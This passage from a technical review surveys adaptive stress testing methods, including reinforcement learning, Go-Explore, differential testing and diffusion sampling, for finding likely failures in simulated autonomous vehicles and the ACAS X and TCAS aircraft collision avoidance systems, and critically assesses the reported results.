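| Tree search at the centre of each region | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| Earlier network, trained at each centre | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, trained at each centre | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| Single adversary, tested at the centres | 25 | −148 | −99 |
| Single adversary, tested throughout each region | 32 | −134 | −92 |

The single adversary converged after about 100 training iterations, while the separately trained recurrent networks were still improving after 500. The single adversary also found the most probable collision. That collision didn't start at any of the 32 centres, so a search restricted to the centres would have missed it.

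The single adversary was less reliable at any particular start. It found collisions at 25 of the centres, while the recurrent networks trained at those centres found collisions at 30, so it missed at least five starts where a collision exists. The 32 out of 32 in the last row comes from an easier test, in which Koren and Kochenderfer sampled starts from all over each region and kept the best result. A tester who wants to know whether a particular start is dangerous should probably train on that start as well.

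### Searching without a miss distance

Deep reinforcement learning relies heavily on the miss distance. Without it, safe runs differ only in their penalties for improbable disturbances, so the agent learns to disturb as little as possible, which usually steers the simulation away from failure.

The same problem occurs in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to complete a long series of actions before scoring any points, so an agent that acts at random almost never learns what works. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) stores the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one without exploring on the way, and explores from there. Once it has found a solution, a second phase trains a network to carry it out reliably. Without knowledge specific to the game, the program scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record.

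Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, adapted this to the crosswalk. The original program recognizes a situation from the state of the game. To treat the simulator as a black box, they instead labelled each situation by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. These labels are crude, because two runs with similar disturbances at step 40 get the same label even if the pedestrian is on the kerb in one and in the road in the other. When a run reaches an existing label, the program keeps the version with the better score or the shorter path. It returns to a stored situation by replaying its disturbances.

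| Scene | Pedestrian starts at | Steps | Miss distance | Solvers that found a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m | 50 of 0.1 s | yes | all three; deep RL found the most probable |
| Medium | 6 m | 50 of 0.1 s | no | tree search and Go-Explore; tree search found the more probable |
| Hard | 6 m | 100 of 0.05 s | no | Go-Explore |

Koren and Kochenderfer gave each solver 100 iterations, and only Go-Explore found a collision on the hard scene. They don't report a percentage saving. The medium and hard scenes cover the same five seconds of the same crossing and differ only in the length of the simulator's time steps. Tree search therefore failed on the hard scene because of the time steps, not because the road situation was more complicated.

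The second phase used the *backward algorithm*, which Salimans and Chen had developed for the same game. Training starts near the end of a run that is known to fail, where only a few steps remain and the failure is easy to reproduce. The starting point then moves back a little at a time until the agent can cause a failure from the beginning of the run. Because the agent still varies its disturbances during training, it can find a more probable failure than the original one.

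The backward algorithm improved every failure that the three solvers had found. In the easy scene, it came very close to the best possible reward when it started from the failures found by tree search or deep reinforcement learning. But it also ran for 100 iterations, with batches ten times as large as in the first phase. Some of the improvement may come from this extra simulation, and Koren and Kochenderfer don't compare the backward algorithm with deep reinforcement learning given the same total budget.

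### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

The backward algorithm can also reduce the computation needed for testing in a slow simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched a simple simulator for a collision and then used the backward algorithm to adapt it to a more detailed one. They began training ten steps from the end and moved the start back four steps whenever a batch contained a failure. If the start moved back five times in a row without a failure, they rejected the original collision as an artefact of the simple simulator. Such artefacts often show up early, when the runs are still short, so rejecting them takes little computation.

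The experiments tested this approach with four differences between the simulators. The table lists the number of simulator steps until the first failure, and the percentages compare the backward algorithm with deep reinforcement learning run directly in the detailed simulator.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Same, starting from the network trained in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps |
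|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 (44.1%) | 15,230 (34.0%) | 25,600 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 (28.5%) | 2,840 (6.1%) | 57,200 |
| No filter to smooth the sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 (41.5%) | 2,750 (6.1%) | 112,000 |
| No model of the laser sensor | 135,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) | not possible | 100,000 |

The percentages leave out the less detailed steps. In the third row, the backward algorithm saved 26,200 detailed steps but needed 112,000 less detailed ones, so it reduced the total computing time only if a less detailed step takes less than about a quarter as long as a detailed one. In practice the difference can be far greater. As a proof of concept, Koren and colleagues connected the method to DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator made by NVIDIA, and found a collision after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At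 that speed, the 265,450 steps they had run in the simple simulator would have taken about 27 days. They didn't run a direct search in DriveSim for comparison, and the driving program was still the simple one from the crosswalk.

Starting from the trained network was faster when it found a failure, but in some trials it found none even though training a new network did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the trained network was already too confident in its choices to explore others. They recommend starting from the trained network and training a new one if that finds no failure.

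The method directs the search towards failures that exist in the simple simulator. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed simulator may have failures with no close equivalent in the simple one. For example, the laser sensor can produce errors that don't occur in a simulator without it. They consider this limitation acceptable for finding a likely and instructive failure, but not for estimating the total probability of failure.

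### Asking people what looks dangerous

Some simulators have no usable disturbance model. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* uses a highway simulator in which the search controls the eight vehicles nearest to the car. Each can change lane to the left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on, which gives 390,625 combinations at every step. The drivers also react to one another, so the likelihood of each combination is hard to estimate.

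The study replaces the log-likelihood with human judgement. People labelled moments from simulated drives as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict their labels and estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. During a tree search, the predicted danger increases the reward at each step. When that uncertainty is high, the reward depends more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

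The study reports no saving in simulator calls, but the search found a different kind of failure. In one of two starting configurations, the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for a median of 32% of a failing run, up from 21% with a reward that used only the distance. The study also tested identifying critical moments from the driving policy's estimates of how much its choice of action mattered, but this made little difference.

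These runs contain more bad driving for an engineer to examine, but they are no longer the most likely failures, because the reward does not account for probability. The reward as printed also increases with every dangerous step before the collision, so it favours long dangerous runs over short ones.

### When the simulator can be differentiated

The solvers described so far learn only from the results of simulated runs. If the simulator and the driving program are both differentiable, a solver can also calculate how a small change in each disturbance would affect the reward. For the crosswalk, one forward run and one backward pass give all 600 derivatives, while estimating them from a black box by changing one disturbance at a time would take 601 runs.

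In the ten-push example, suppose a safe run loses 5 reward for every unit the object falls short of 10. The derivative of the reward with respect to a push *x* is 5 − *x* while the object is short, and −*x* once it has failed. Moving each push by a tenth of its derivative shrinks the differences between the pushes by 10% per update, so after 22 updates they are less than a tenth of their original size. The average push rises to about 1 and fluctuates around that value, but settles if the updates become smaller. The method therefore reaches ten equal pushes from almost any start, without random trial and error.

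Few complete driving systems are this smooth. A collision either happens or it doesn't, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the search needs a smooth miss distance instead. The robustness measures that many falsification programs use can also be non-smooth, though Corso and colleagues point to work that approximates them with smooth functions. Rules inside the driving program can also make derivatives zero or undefined. The crosswalk program does not respond to a pedestrian until he steps into the road, so until then the derivative of the car's braking with respect to his position is zero, and at the kerb it doesn't exist.

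A search that follows derivatives also reaches only the nearest peak. If the object can fail at −11 as well as at +10, and the miss distance measures how far it is from the nearer threshold, a search that starts from any run ending below −0.5 leads to the failure at −11. About 44% of random runs end there. A tester who started from one of them would find the less likely failure and see no sign that a more likely one existed.

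### What the solvers guarantee

Lee and colleagues note that their type of tree search converges to the optimal solution as the number of iterations grows. This result applies in the limit, so a tester can't use it to judge how good the answer is after 2,000 or two million iterations.

In newer theoretical work, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) developed a tree search for simulators that don't quite match reality. They show that the error in its estimate of the value at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of simulations, a rate comparable to that of standard tree search. At that rate, making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many simulations. The rate leaves out a constant factor, which may be large when runs are long. It also applies to the estimated value at the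 root, whereas a tester wants to know how far the best run found is from the best run possible.

Deep reinforcement learning has no comparable guarantee. Trust region policy optimization generally improves the policy with each update, but it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a very different failure would score higher. Corso and colleagues also warn that training can be brittle and need many simulations.

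Scenes where the most likely failure is known in advance give the most direct evidence of how close a solver gets to it. In the easy scene of the Go-Explore study, the average disturbance at every step leads to a collision, so the best possible reward is zero. Deep reinforcement learning did best of the three solvers but still wasn't near zero after 100 iterations, even though a short run and a miss distance also made the search easier. A tester can run the same kind of check by planting a fault whose most likely trigger is easy to calculate and seeing how close the solver gets to that trigger.

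On a real problem, any failure the search finds gives a lower limit for the log-likelihood of the most likely failure. The only upper limit available without further analysis is the log-likelihood of the most probable run, whether or not it fails. In the two-metre crosswalk scene, these limits are −62 and 0 on the scale of the reward, and more searching can only raise the lower one. Adaptive stress testing therefore returns the most likely failure it found, which may not be the most likely one that exists. If several solvers with different starting points agree on a failure, that is some evidence that no much likelier one exists. The evidence is weaker if they all used the same miss distance, because a bad miss distance can mislead them all in the same way.

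## Aircraft collision avoidance: what the search found

Lee and colleagues first used adaptive stress testing on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace TCAS. Later searches compared the two systems directly. All the searches used prototypes of ACAS X from before 2019, so the failures they found may not occur in the finished system.

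### What the two systems do

The United States and many other countries require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry a collision avoidance system. Since 1993, that system has been TCAS. It tracks nearby aircraft and first issues a traffic alert to warn the pilots that one is close. If there is still a risk of collision, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction about how fast to climb or descend, usually 20 to 40 seconds before the aircraft would collide. The mildest advisories only prohibit either climbing or descending. Stronger ones call for a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, and the system can later increase the rate to 2,500 or reverse the direction. When both aircraft carry a system, the systems exchange messages to avoid sending both pilots in the same vertical direction. Neither TCAS nor the version of ACAS X in these studies can advise a turn.

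TCAS follows hand-written rules. ACAS X takes the same inputs and gives the same kinds of advisory, but its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process in which the system can't observe everything about the other aircraft. They solved it by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end of the problem to find the best decision at each earlier point. They wanted fewer collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts. Under TCAS, unnecessary alerts would become much more common as air traffic grows.

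The failure event is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically at the same time. Nobody expects a collision avoidance system to eliminate these events, because its sensors are imperfect, pilots take time to react, and a system that issued an advisory at the slightest risk would alert far too often.

### The simulated encounter

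The simulator ran a copy of the FAA's compiled ACAS X program for each aircraft. The starting positions and speeds for two-aircraft encounters came from the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model. For three aircraft, Lee and colleagues used the Star model and set the distances so that the aircraft would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. Each run lasted up to 50 seconds, in one-second steps.

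The disturbances are the turn rate, vertical rate and change in airspeed that each pilot intends at each step. The encounter model generates these, and the search chooses among them by setting the random seed. Everything else is deterministic. After the first advisory, the pilot keeps flying as intended for five seconds and then complies perfectly. When the system strengthens or reverses an advisory, the pilot follows the old one for three more seconds before switching. Advisories only concern vertical movement, so the search can still set the aircraft's turns and airspeed while the pilot complies.

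These assumptions exclude some kinds of failure. The sensors have no noise, so the search can't cause a near collision through random errors in the other aircraft's measured position. The simulated pilots can't disobey an advisory for more than a few seconds, so no search in this simulator could have found two real cases in which pilots did. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* describes a 2001 encounter over Japan in which the crew of a Boeing 747 followed air traffic control instead of their TCAS advisory and missed another airliner by a few metres. A similar conflict the following year ended in the collision over Überlingen in Germany.

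Lee and colleagues guided the search with a miss distance, the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Contrary to what they say, this distance isn't always smallest in a near collision, because the failure region is much wider than it is tall. Two aircraft that pass 150 feet apart, one directly above the other, are safe, while two that are 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically are in a near collision, despite a miss distance of 498 feet. Among safe runs, the measure therefore favours those where one aircraft passes directly over the other, even when a run with more horizontal distance would need a smaller change to become a failure. Dividing the horizontal distance by 500 feet and the vertical distance by 100 feet, and taking the larger result, would give a measure that is below 1 exactly when the aircraft are in a near collision.

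### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues found a near collision in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched and in 25 of the 100 three-aircraft encounters. When a search found none, they couldn't tell whether no near collision was possible from that start or the search had missed one.

The 2015 study also compared the tree search with random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Both methods ran on the same laptop with the same time limits, which ranged from 500 to 2,500 seconds. The tree search found more near collisions as the limit increased, and random sampling found none at any limit.

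Random sampling found no near collisions, which is slightly surprising. In large Monte Carlo studies with starts from the same encounter model, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters. At that rate, 1,000 random runs from each of the 100 starts would produce about 17 near collisions. Lee and colleagues don't report how many runs the sampler completed, so the number may have been far lower. The Monte Carlo studies also include sensor noise and altimeter errors, which cause additional near collisions. Finally, most of the risk may come from a few unusually dangerous starts, and the 100 encounters may not have included any of them.

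There is only weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion in the 2015 study that tree search is also better than random sampling at maximizing the likelihood of failures. They compared the average reward over all 100 encounters, but at least 80 or so ended without a near collision, and the rewards for those include the miss distance. The averages are roughly between −2,200 and −1,400, while the failure they describe in most detail has a log-likelihood of only about −40, so the averages must mostly reflect how far apart the aircraft were in safe runs. Random sampling found no failures, so the likelihoods of failures found by the two methods cannot be compared.

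### Why 18% is not a collision rate

The search found near collisions in 18% of two-aircraft encounters, about a thousand times the Monte Carlo rate of 1.7 in 10,000. Most of this difference arises because a Monte Carlo study runs each encounter once with random disturbances, whereas the search tries many sequences of disturbances from the same start and looks for one that causes a near collision. An encounter counts the same towards the 18% whether half of its random runs would end in a near collision or only one in ten million would.

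The starting conditions are also far more dangerous than ordinary flight, because Lee and colleagues drew ones that were likely to lead to a near collision. Even the Monte Carlo rate is per encounter, so an analyst would have to multiply it by the number of such encounters per flight hour to get a rate per flight hour.

The 25% for three aircraft is even further from an estimate of risk, because the Star model isn't based on radar data. The two percentages also aren't evidence that encounters with three aircraft are more dangerous than those with two, because the starts came from different models and the searches used different numbers of iterations (1,000 for three aircraft and 2,000 for two).

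### Aircraft that cross during the pilot's delay

Several of the 18 near collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude just after an advisory. In the example that Lee and colleagues examine, two aircraft turn towards each other, which shortens the time until they meet. Aircraft 1 also changes its vertical speed twice before the first advisory.

ACAS X then advises aircraft 1 to climb and aircraft 2 not to climb. This makes sense if aircraft 1 stays above aircraft 2. But pilot 1 continues flying as intended for the next five seconds, during which the aircraft pass through the same altitude. When pilot 1 begins to climb, aircraft 1 is below aircraft 2, so the climb brings them closer together. ACAS X reverses the advisories to descend for aircraft 1 and climb for aircraft 2. The pilots take another three seconds to react, and the near collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

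An example shows why the reversal works so slowly. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, when the reversal arrives. It climbs 75 feet during the three-second delay. The pilot then accelerates downwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the expected response in the simulator to an advisory of this strength. The aircraft climbs another 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it takes to stop climbing. By then it has risen 114 feet since the reversal arrived, more than the 100 feet used to define a near collision. It returns to its starting altitude about 12 seconds after the reversal arrives.

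None of these conditions alone would have caused the near collision. Lee and colleagues found that this was typical, and that most of the failures came from a combination of turns, vertical manoeuvres and unlucky timing.

### Three aircraft that all hold their altitude

The most important three-aircraft failure came from the coordination messages, which assign one aircraft to go above and the other below, but only for one pair at a time. With three aircraft, normally one goes above both of the others, one goes below both, and the third receives conflicting messages to stay above one and below the other. The third aircraft holds its altitude while the others climb or descend.

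In the failure, all three aircraft receive conflicting messages. This can happen if the first aircraft is supposed to pass above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Each plan is sensible for its pair, but the three plans cannot all be carried out together. This circular conflict can arise only if at least one pair plans to swap its order in altitude, or if the order changes between one decision and the next.

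The advisories in the 2015 study fit this explanation. ACAS X first advises one aircraft to descend, another to climb, and the third to climb through another aircraft's altitude. It then replaces these with a multi-threat advisory for each aircraft, and all three pilots follow the same vertical rate. The pilots comply perfectly, but the aircraft keep getting closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The near collision occurs after 38 seconds, about when the aircraft would have met without a collision avoidance system.

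Unlike in the previous failure, a faster pilot response would probably not have helped here, because the advisories themselves provided no separation between the aircraft. A designer can therefore trace the failure to one part of the system, the pairwise messages.

### What the developers made of the failures

Lee and colleagues reported the failures to the ACAS X development team. They had sorted them by hand into the groups below.

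| What happens | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The aircraft cross in altitude during the pilot's delay | Found in several encounters, usually with other causes |
| One aircraft turns fast while the other descends fast | Operationally very unlikely |
| A pilot manoeuvres against the advisory before complying | Very rare, and ACAS X resolves most such cases |
| A pilot in level flight suddenly climbs or dives towards a passing aircraft | Extremely rare, even more so than the model predicts |
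| Three aircraft all receive conflicting messages | Very rare but important, and already known to the developers |
| One aircraft is caught between another below and a third descending from above | Extremely difficult, perhaps with no good solution |

The developers of both TCAS and ACAS X were already working on the conflicting messages. They also knew about failures in which pilots accelerate against an advisory, and asked for more interesting ones, so later searches heavily penalized such manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues don't name any change to ACAS X prompted by a failure that the search discovered first.

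The designers could make ACAS X issue advisories earlier, in case a pilot manoeuvres suddenly. They might not want this change, because the system would then also issue advisories in many encounters where the aircraft would have passed each other safely.

The search found the coordination problem without any information about how ACAS X works, which is encouraging. The developers knew the problem was real, so finding it is a better test of the method than finding a failure whose importance is in doubt. The many failures that Lee and colleagues judged implausible are harder to interpret. They might be the most likely failures that remain in a very safe system, in which case the search worked as intended. Or the encounter model might give too much probability to manoeuvres that pilots rarely make, and more plausible failures might rank below the implausible ones.

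There is some evidence that the ranking is unreliable. In one near collision from the later searches, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. Lee and colleagues call this kind of flying operationally very rare, but the near collision has a probability density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, the highest of any they describe. The altitude crossing in the previous example has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A likely reason is that the objective does not penalize an improbable start. If an aircraft is already climbing very fast when the run begins, its most probable next action is to keep climbing.

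### Searching two simulators at once

Before a new system replaces an old one, engineers want to know whether it fails anywhere that the old one did not. In 2018, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, searched for encounters in which either ACAS X or TCAS fails and the other succeeds. If they had searched for failures of ACAS X alone and replayed each one with TCAS, most of the search might have gone into encounters in which both systems fail.

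*Differential stress testing* runs two copies of the simulator. Both aircraft carry the system under test in one copy and the baseline system in the other. The search gives both copies the same seed at every step, so the pilots behave identically until the two systems issue different advisories. After that, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different disturbances.

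The reward combines the results of the two copies.

| | Near collision | No near collision |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | +*R* | −*d*₁ |
| Baseline | −*R* | +*d*₂ |

*R* is the failure bonus, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the miss distances in the two simulators. At each step, the reward also includes the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulators. The total reward is therefore highest when the system under test fails, the baseline keeps the aircraft far apart, and the pilots' behaviour is probable.

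The reward doesn't guarantee that a differential search will find the most likely path on which the system under test fails and the baseline doesn't, although Lee and colleagues say that it finds this path. In an ordinary search, the miss distance counts only in safe runs, so it can't affect how failures are ranked. In a differential search, the baseline stays safe in every run the tester is looking for, so its miss distance, *d*₂, is part of the score. Suppose that ACAS X fails in two runs. In the first, TCAS keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart, and the two log-likelihoods add up to −40. In the second, TCAS keeps them 3,000 feet apart, and the log-likelihoods add up to −140. If the distances are in feet, the second run scores 2,300 more than the first, even though its disturbances are far less probable. The search may therefore rank encounters in which the two systems produce very different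 results above encounters that are more likely to happen.

Giving every safe baseline run the same fixed reward would remove this problem. The search would lose some guidance about which runs are close to the target result, but a tester could restore it by counting *d*₂ in the reward only up to a modest limit.

The reward includes the log-likelihoods from both simulators, but the search would need only the one from the ACAS X simulator to rank the failures of ACAS X by likelihood. As long as the two systems issue the same advisories, both simulators draw the same disturbances, and the reward counts their log-likelihood twice. After the systems diverge, the reward also includes the log-likelihood of disturbances in the baseline simulator that played no part in the failure.

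### Where each system fails alone

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoided. They kept the ten runs with the highest rewards from each search, 27,000 in total. Each search took three hours on one processor, so the whole experiment took about 8,100 processor hours (equivalent to 11 months on one processor). In the journal article, they repeated the experiment to look for failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided.

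| | Near collisions among 27,000 runs | Starts that led to them, out of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

Individual encounters show how the two systems differ. In one, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both to level off, but they can't do so in time. After an advisory, an aircraft at that speed travels another 350 feet during the pilot's delay and about 305 feet while it levels off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Together the two aircraft cover about 1,300 feet, so they will cross in altitude if they are vertically closer than that when the advisory arrives. In the simulation, they cross, and ACAS X then strengthens its advisory in the original direction, which brings them back together. TCAS issues no advisory, and the aircraft pass safely.

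In two other encounters, TCAS succeeds because it issues its advisories earlier. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of ACAS X to its waiting longer to avoid unnecessary alerts. Waiting greatly reduces the number of alerts. In a separate simulation of 293,101 encounters, ACAS X alerted 121,267 aircraft, 52% fewer than the 252,656 that TCAS alerted.

TCAS failed differently. In one case, two aircraft approach each other almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issues its first advisories just as they cross. By the time the pilots respond, the advisories are directing the aircraft back toward each other. TCAS reverses them, but the delay causes the aircraft to cross a second and then a third time, and the third crossing is a near collision. ACAS X issues its advisories slightly earlier and doesn't change them.

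Lee and colleagues suspect that ACAS X did better here because it estimates vertical speed more accurately. Both systems have to estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from successive altitude reports rounded to the nearest 25 feet, and ACAS X uses a more sophisticated filter to do so.

### Whether the counts can rank the systems

The search found 39% more near collisions for TCAS than for ACAS X. Monte Carlo studies also show that ACAS X is safer, and the search counts add very little to that evidence, though Lee and colleagues find the agreement reassuring.

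How ACAS X compares with TCAS depends on what is counted. ACAS X had 28% fewer near collisions (28 against 39), but 55% fewer starts that led to one (10 against 22). Counting starts is probably better, because up to ten near collisions can come from the same search and may be nearly identical. If the two systems were equally likely to fail from a random start, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. For 28 to 39, the figure is about 22%, even if every near collision is treated as independent.

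More searches would reduce the effect of chance, but the counts would still not measure risk. A near collision that happens in one encounter in a thousand counts the same as one that happens in one in a billion. The counts also depend on how easily the search finds each system's failures. If failures develop gradually with TCAS and suddenly with ACAS X, the miss distance will guide the search to TCAS's failures more easily, even if the two systems are equally safe.

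The Monte Carlo comparisons avoid these problems. In them, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% relative to TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. The set with the 17% reduction has about 75 million encounters. If these encounters all carry equal weight, TCAS had about 33,000 near collisions and ACAS X about 27,000, a difference too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

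The size of the advantage is still uncertain. In this later comparison, the reduction was 20% on encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model. The 2015 study used 1.5 million encounters from the same model and found a reduction of 65%, with risk ratios of 0.0028 for ACAS X and 0.008 for TCAS. (A risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it.) The later comparison used a newer prototype and may have used different simulation settings, but Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference.

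The Monte Carlo results are much better evidence than the differential search that ACAS X is safer overall, but an average can hide encounters in which it does worse. The search found ten starts where replacing TCAS with ACAS X would turn a safe encounter into a near collision. Lee and colleagues judged all of the near collisions from these starts to be operationally rare. That judgement, together with the Monte Carlo results, justified accepting these near collisions in exchange for greater overall safety.

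### ACAS X in 2026

RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the case for certifying it. ACAS X is now a family of systems, and the searches used two prototypes of the airliner version, ACAS Xa (versions 0.8.5 and 0.10.3). *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* later applied the method to a prototype for small drones, ACAS sXu, using deep reinforcement learning instead of tree search.

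By early 2026, regulators in the United States and Europe had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace, according to FlightGlobal. It had not yet replaced TCAS, and a bill before Congress would have pressed the FAA to plan for its widespread adoption.

The bill followed a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the airliner's TCAS had worked as designed. It didn't issue a resolution advisory because its designers had disabled these advisories at low altitude. The FAA's manager for TCAS, Neal Suchy, told the investigators that ACAS Xa has similar limits and would also have issued only a traffic alert. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of ACAS Xr, the version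 for helicopters, would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

The stress tests of ACAS Xa could not have revealed this weakness, because the encounter model leaves out encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground.

The NTSB recommended moving both new and existing aircraft to ACAS X, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by ALPA, the pilots' union. Congress has moved more slowly on ACAS X than on other equipment. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* describes a bill that would have the FAA study whether ACAS Xa could issue alerts and advisories at lower altitudes. On 17 November 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed in principle to require many aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports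 that Congress still has to approve the agreement. The requirement it describes does not cover ACAS X.

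## A commercial truck planner, and the search for many failures

Lee and colleagues could sort their near mid-air collisions into six groups because they had run hundreds of searches from different starts. From each start, adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for a single path, but an engineer often needs more than one. Suppose a truck can hit a car that cuts in ahead of it either because its sensors place the car too far to the left or because they place it too far ahead. The search reports only the more probable error, and repairing that fault leaves the other in place. The second fault may even cause most of the collisions, as the sensor errors did in the invented crosswalk example.

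The tester can repair the first fault and search again, but each round requires a new version of the software and a new search. Even a long search may keep returning one kind of failure and miss the others, a problem known as *mode collapse*. This is partly intended with the standard reward, since an optimal agent would produce the same path every time. Adding a bonus for dissimilar failures counteracts mode collapse but changes what the search maximizes. The tester can also draw samples from the failure distribution instead of maximizing.

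### Learning the failure distribution

The failure distribution is the disturbance model restricted to runs that fail, so samples from it contain each kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. A tester can get such samples by running random simulations and discarding the safe runs, but this can be extremely slow. To get true failures for comparison, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues did this for a simulated lunar lander in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). The lander missed its pad about once in 1.8 million runs, so they needed two billion runs, which would take 520 days on one processor core.

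Delecki and colleagues' faster method uses a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random numbers to a disturbance sequence in many small steps until nothing of the original remains. The network learns to undo these steps, so it can then turn pure random numbers into a new sequence that resembles the training data. They also give the network each run's miss distance, so that they can later request sequences with a particular miss distance, including one that counts as failure.

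At first there are few failures to learn from, or none, so the method approaches them in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them, and train the network on the results.
2. Ask the network for new sequences with miss distances between the current cutoff and failure, and simulate those.
3. Lower the cutoff so that only the least safe share of the new batch falls below it. Retrain the network on every run so far that meets the previous cutoff.
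4. Repeat until the cutoff reaches failure.

In the ten-push example, suppose the tester keeps the 30% of runs that end furthest forward, and the network learns each group perfectly. The first five cutoffs are 1.66, 4.24, 6.09, 7.60 and 8.90, and the sixth batch reaches 10. A failure with a probability of one in a million would take twelve batches, or 6,000 runs at 500 per batch, whereas random sampling would need a million runs on average to produce one.

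The method has two weak points. It uses the disturbance model only for the first batch, so if the network later generates one kind of failure too often, nothing corrects the error. It also depends on the miss distance. If a sensor fault causes a collision only when it lasts a full second, and shorter faults leave the car well clear of everything, the method discards the shorter faults in the early rounds and the network may never learn to generate the longer ones.

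Delecki and colleagues tested the method on five problems. The table shows the two with the most disturbance values per run, which are the lander and a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground. *Density* is high when the sampled failures lie where true failures are common. *Coverage* is the share of true failures with a sampled failure nearby. The *cross-entropy method* repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two Gaussians, to the least safe runs.

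| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Share of runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander (400 values) | Diffusion sampling | 0.65 | 0.88 | 67% |
| | AST | 0.11 | 0.03 | 91% |
| | Cross-entropy method | – | – | 0% |
| F-16 (1,200 values) | Diffusion sampling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69% |
| | AST | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |
| | Cross-entropy method | 0.74 | 0.34 | 42% |

On the lander, AST made more of its runs fail than diffusion sampling did, but those runs resembled only 3% of the true failures. Delecki and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse. That explanation fits the lander, which has two distinct kinds of failure. It fits the F-16 less well, because they found only one kind of failure there and AST's coverage was even lower. AST's failures there must have been either nearly identical or in a region where true failures seldom occur. The share of failing runs on the F-16 also varied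 so much between repeats that some trained agents must have found almost no failures.

Simple distributions can also miss some kinds of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method on several driving scenarios. In one, the cross-entropy method missed two regions that contained many of the true failures. In another, it sampled too few of the common failures and too many of a rare one.

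### Two alternatives

Delecki and colleagues had already sampled failure distributions in their 2023 paper, *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, using differentiable simulators. They treated the problem as Bayesian inference, where the disturbance model is the prior, the observation is that the run failed, and the failure distribution is the posterior. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses derivatives to make large moves towards probable sequences instead of moving at random.

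Safe runs have zero probability under the failure distribution, so the derivatives there can't guide the search. Delecki and colleagues therefore subtract *d*²/(2ε) from a safe run's log probability instead of ruling the run out, where *d* is the miss distance and ε is a small constant. With ε at 0.01, a miss of 1 unit lowers the log probability by 50, while a miss of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.5. Some samples are therefore near misses, which the tester has to discard.

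At the crosswalk, 78% of the new sampler's samples were collisions, compared with 0.05% of random runs. The random runs collided only because of sensor errors. The sampler also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, including some where the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. In a second test, a neural network balanced a pendulum, and the sampler showed that the network was weaker on one side. Falls in the negative direction had an average log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −28.1 in the positive direction.

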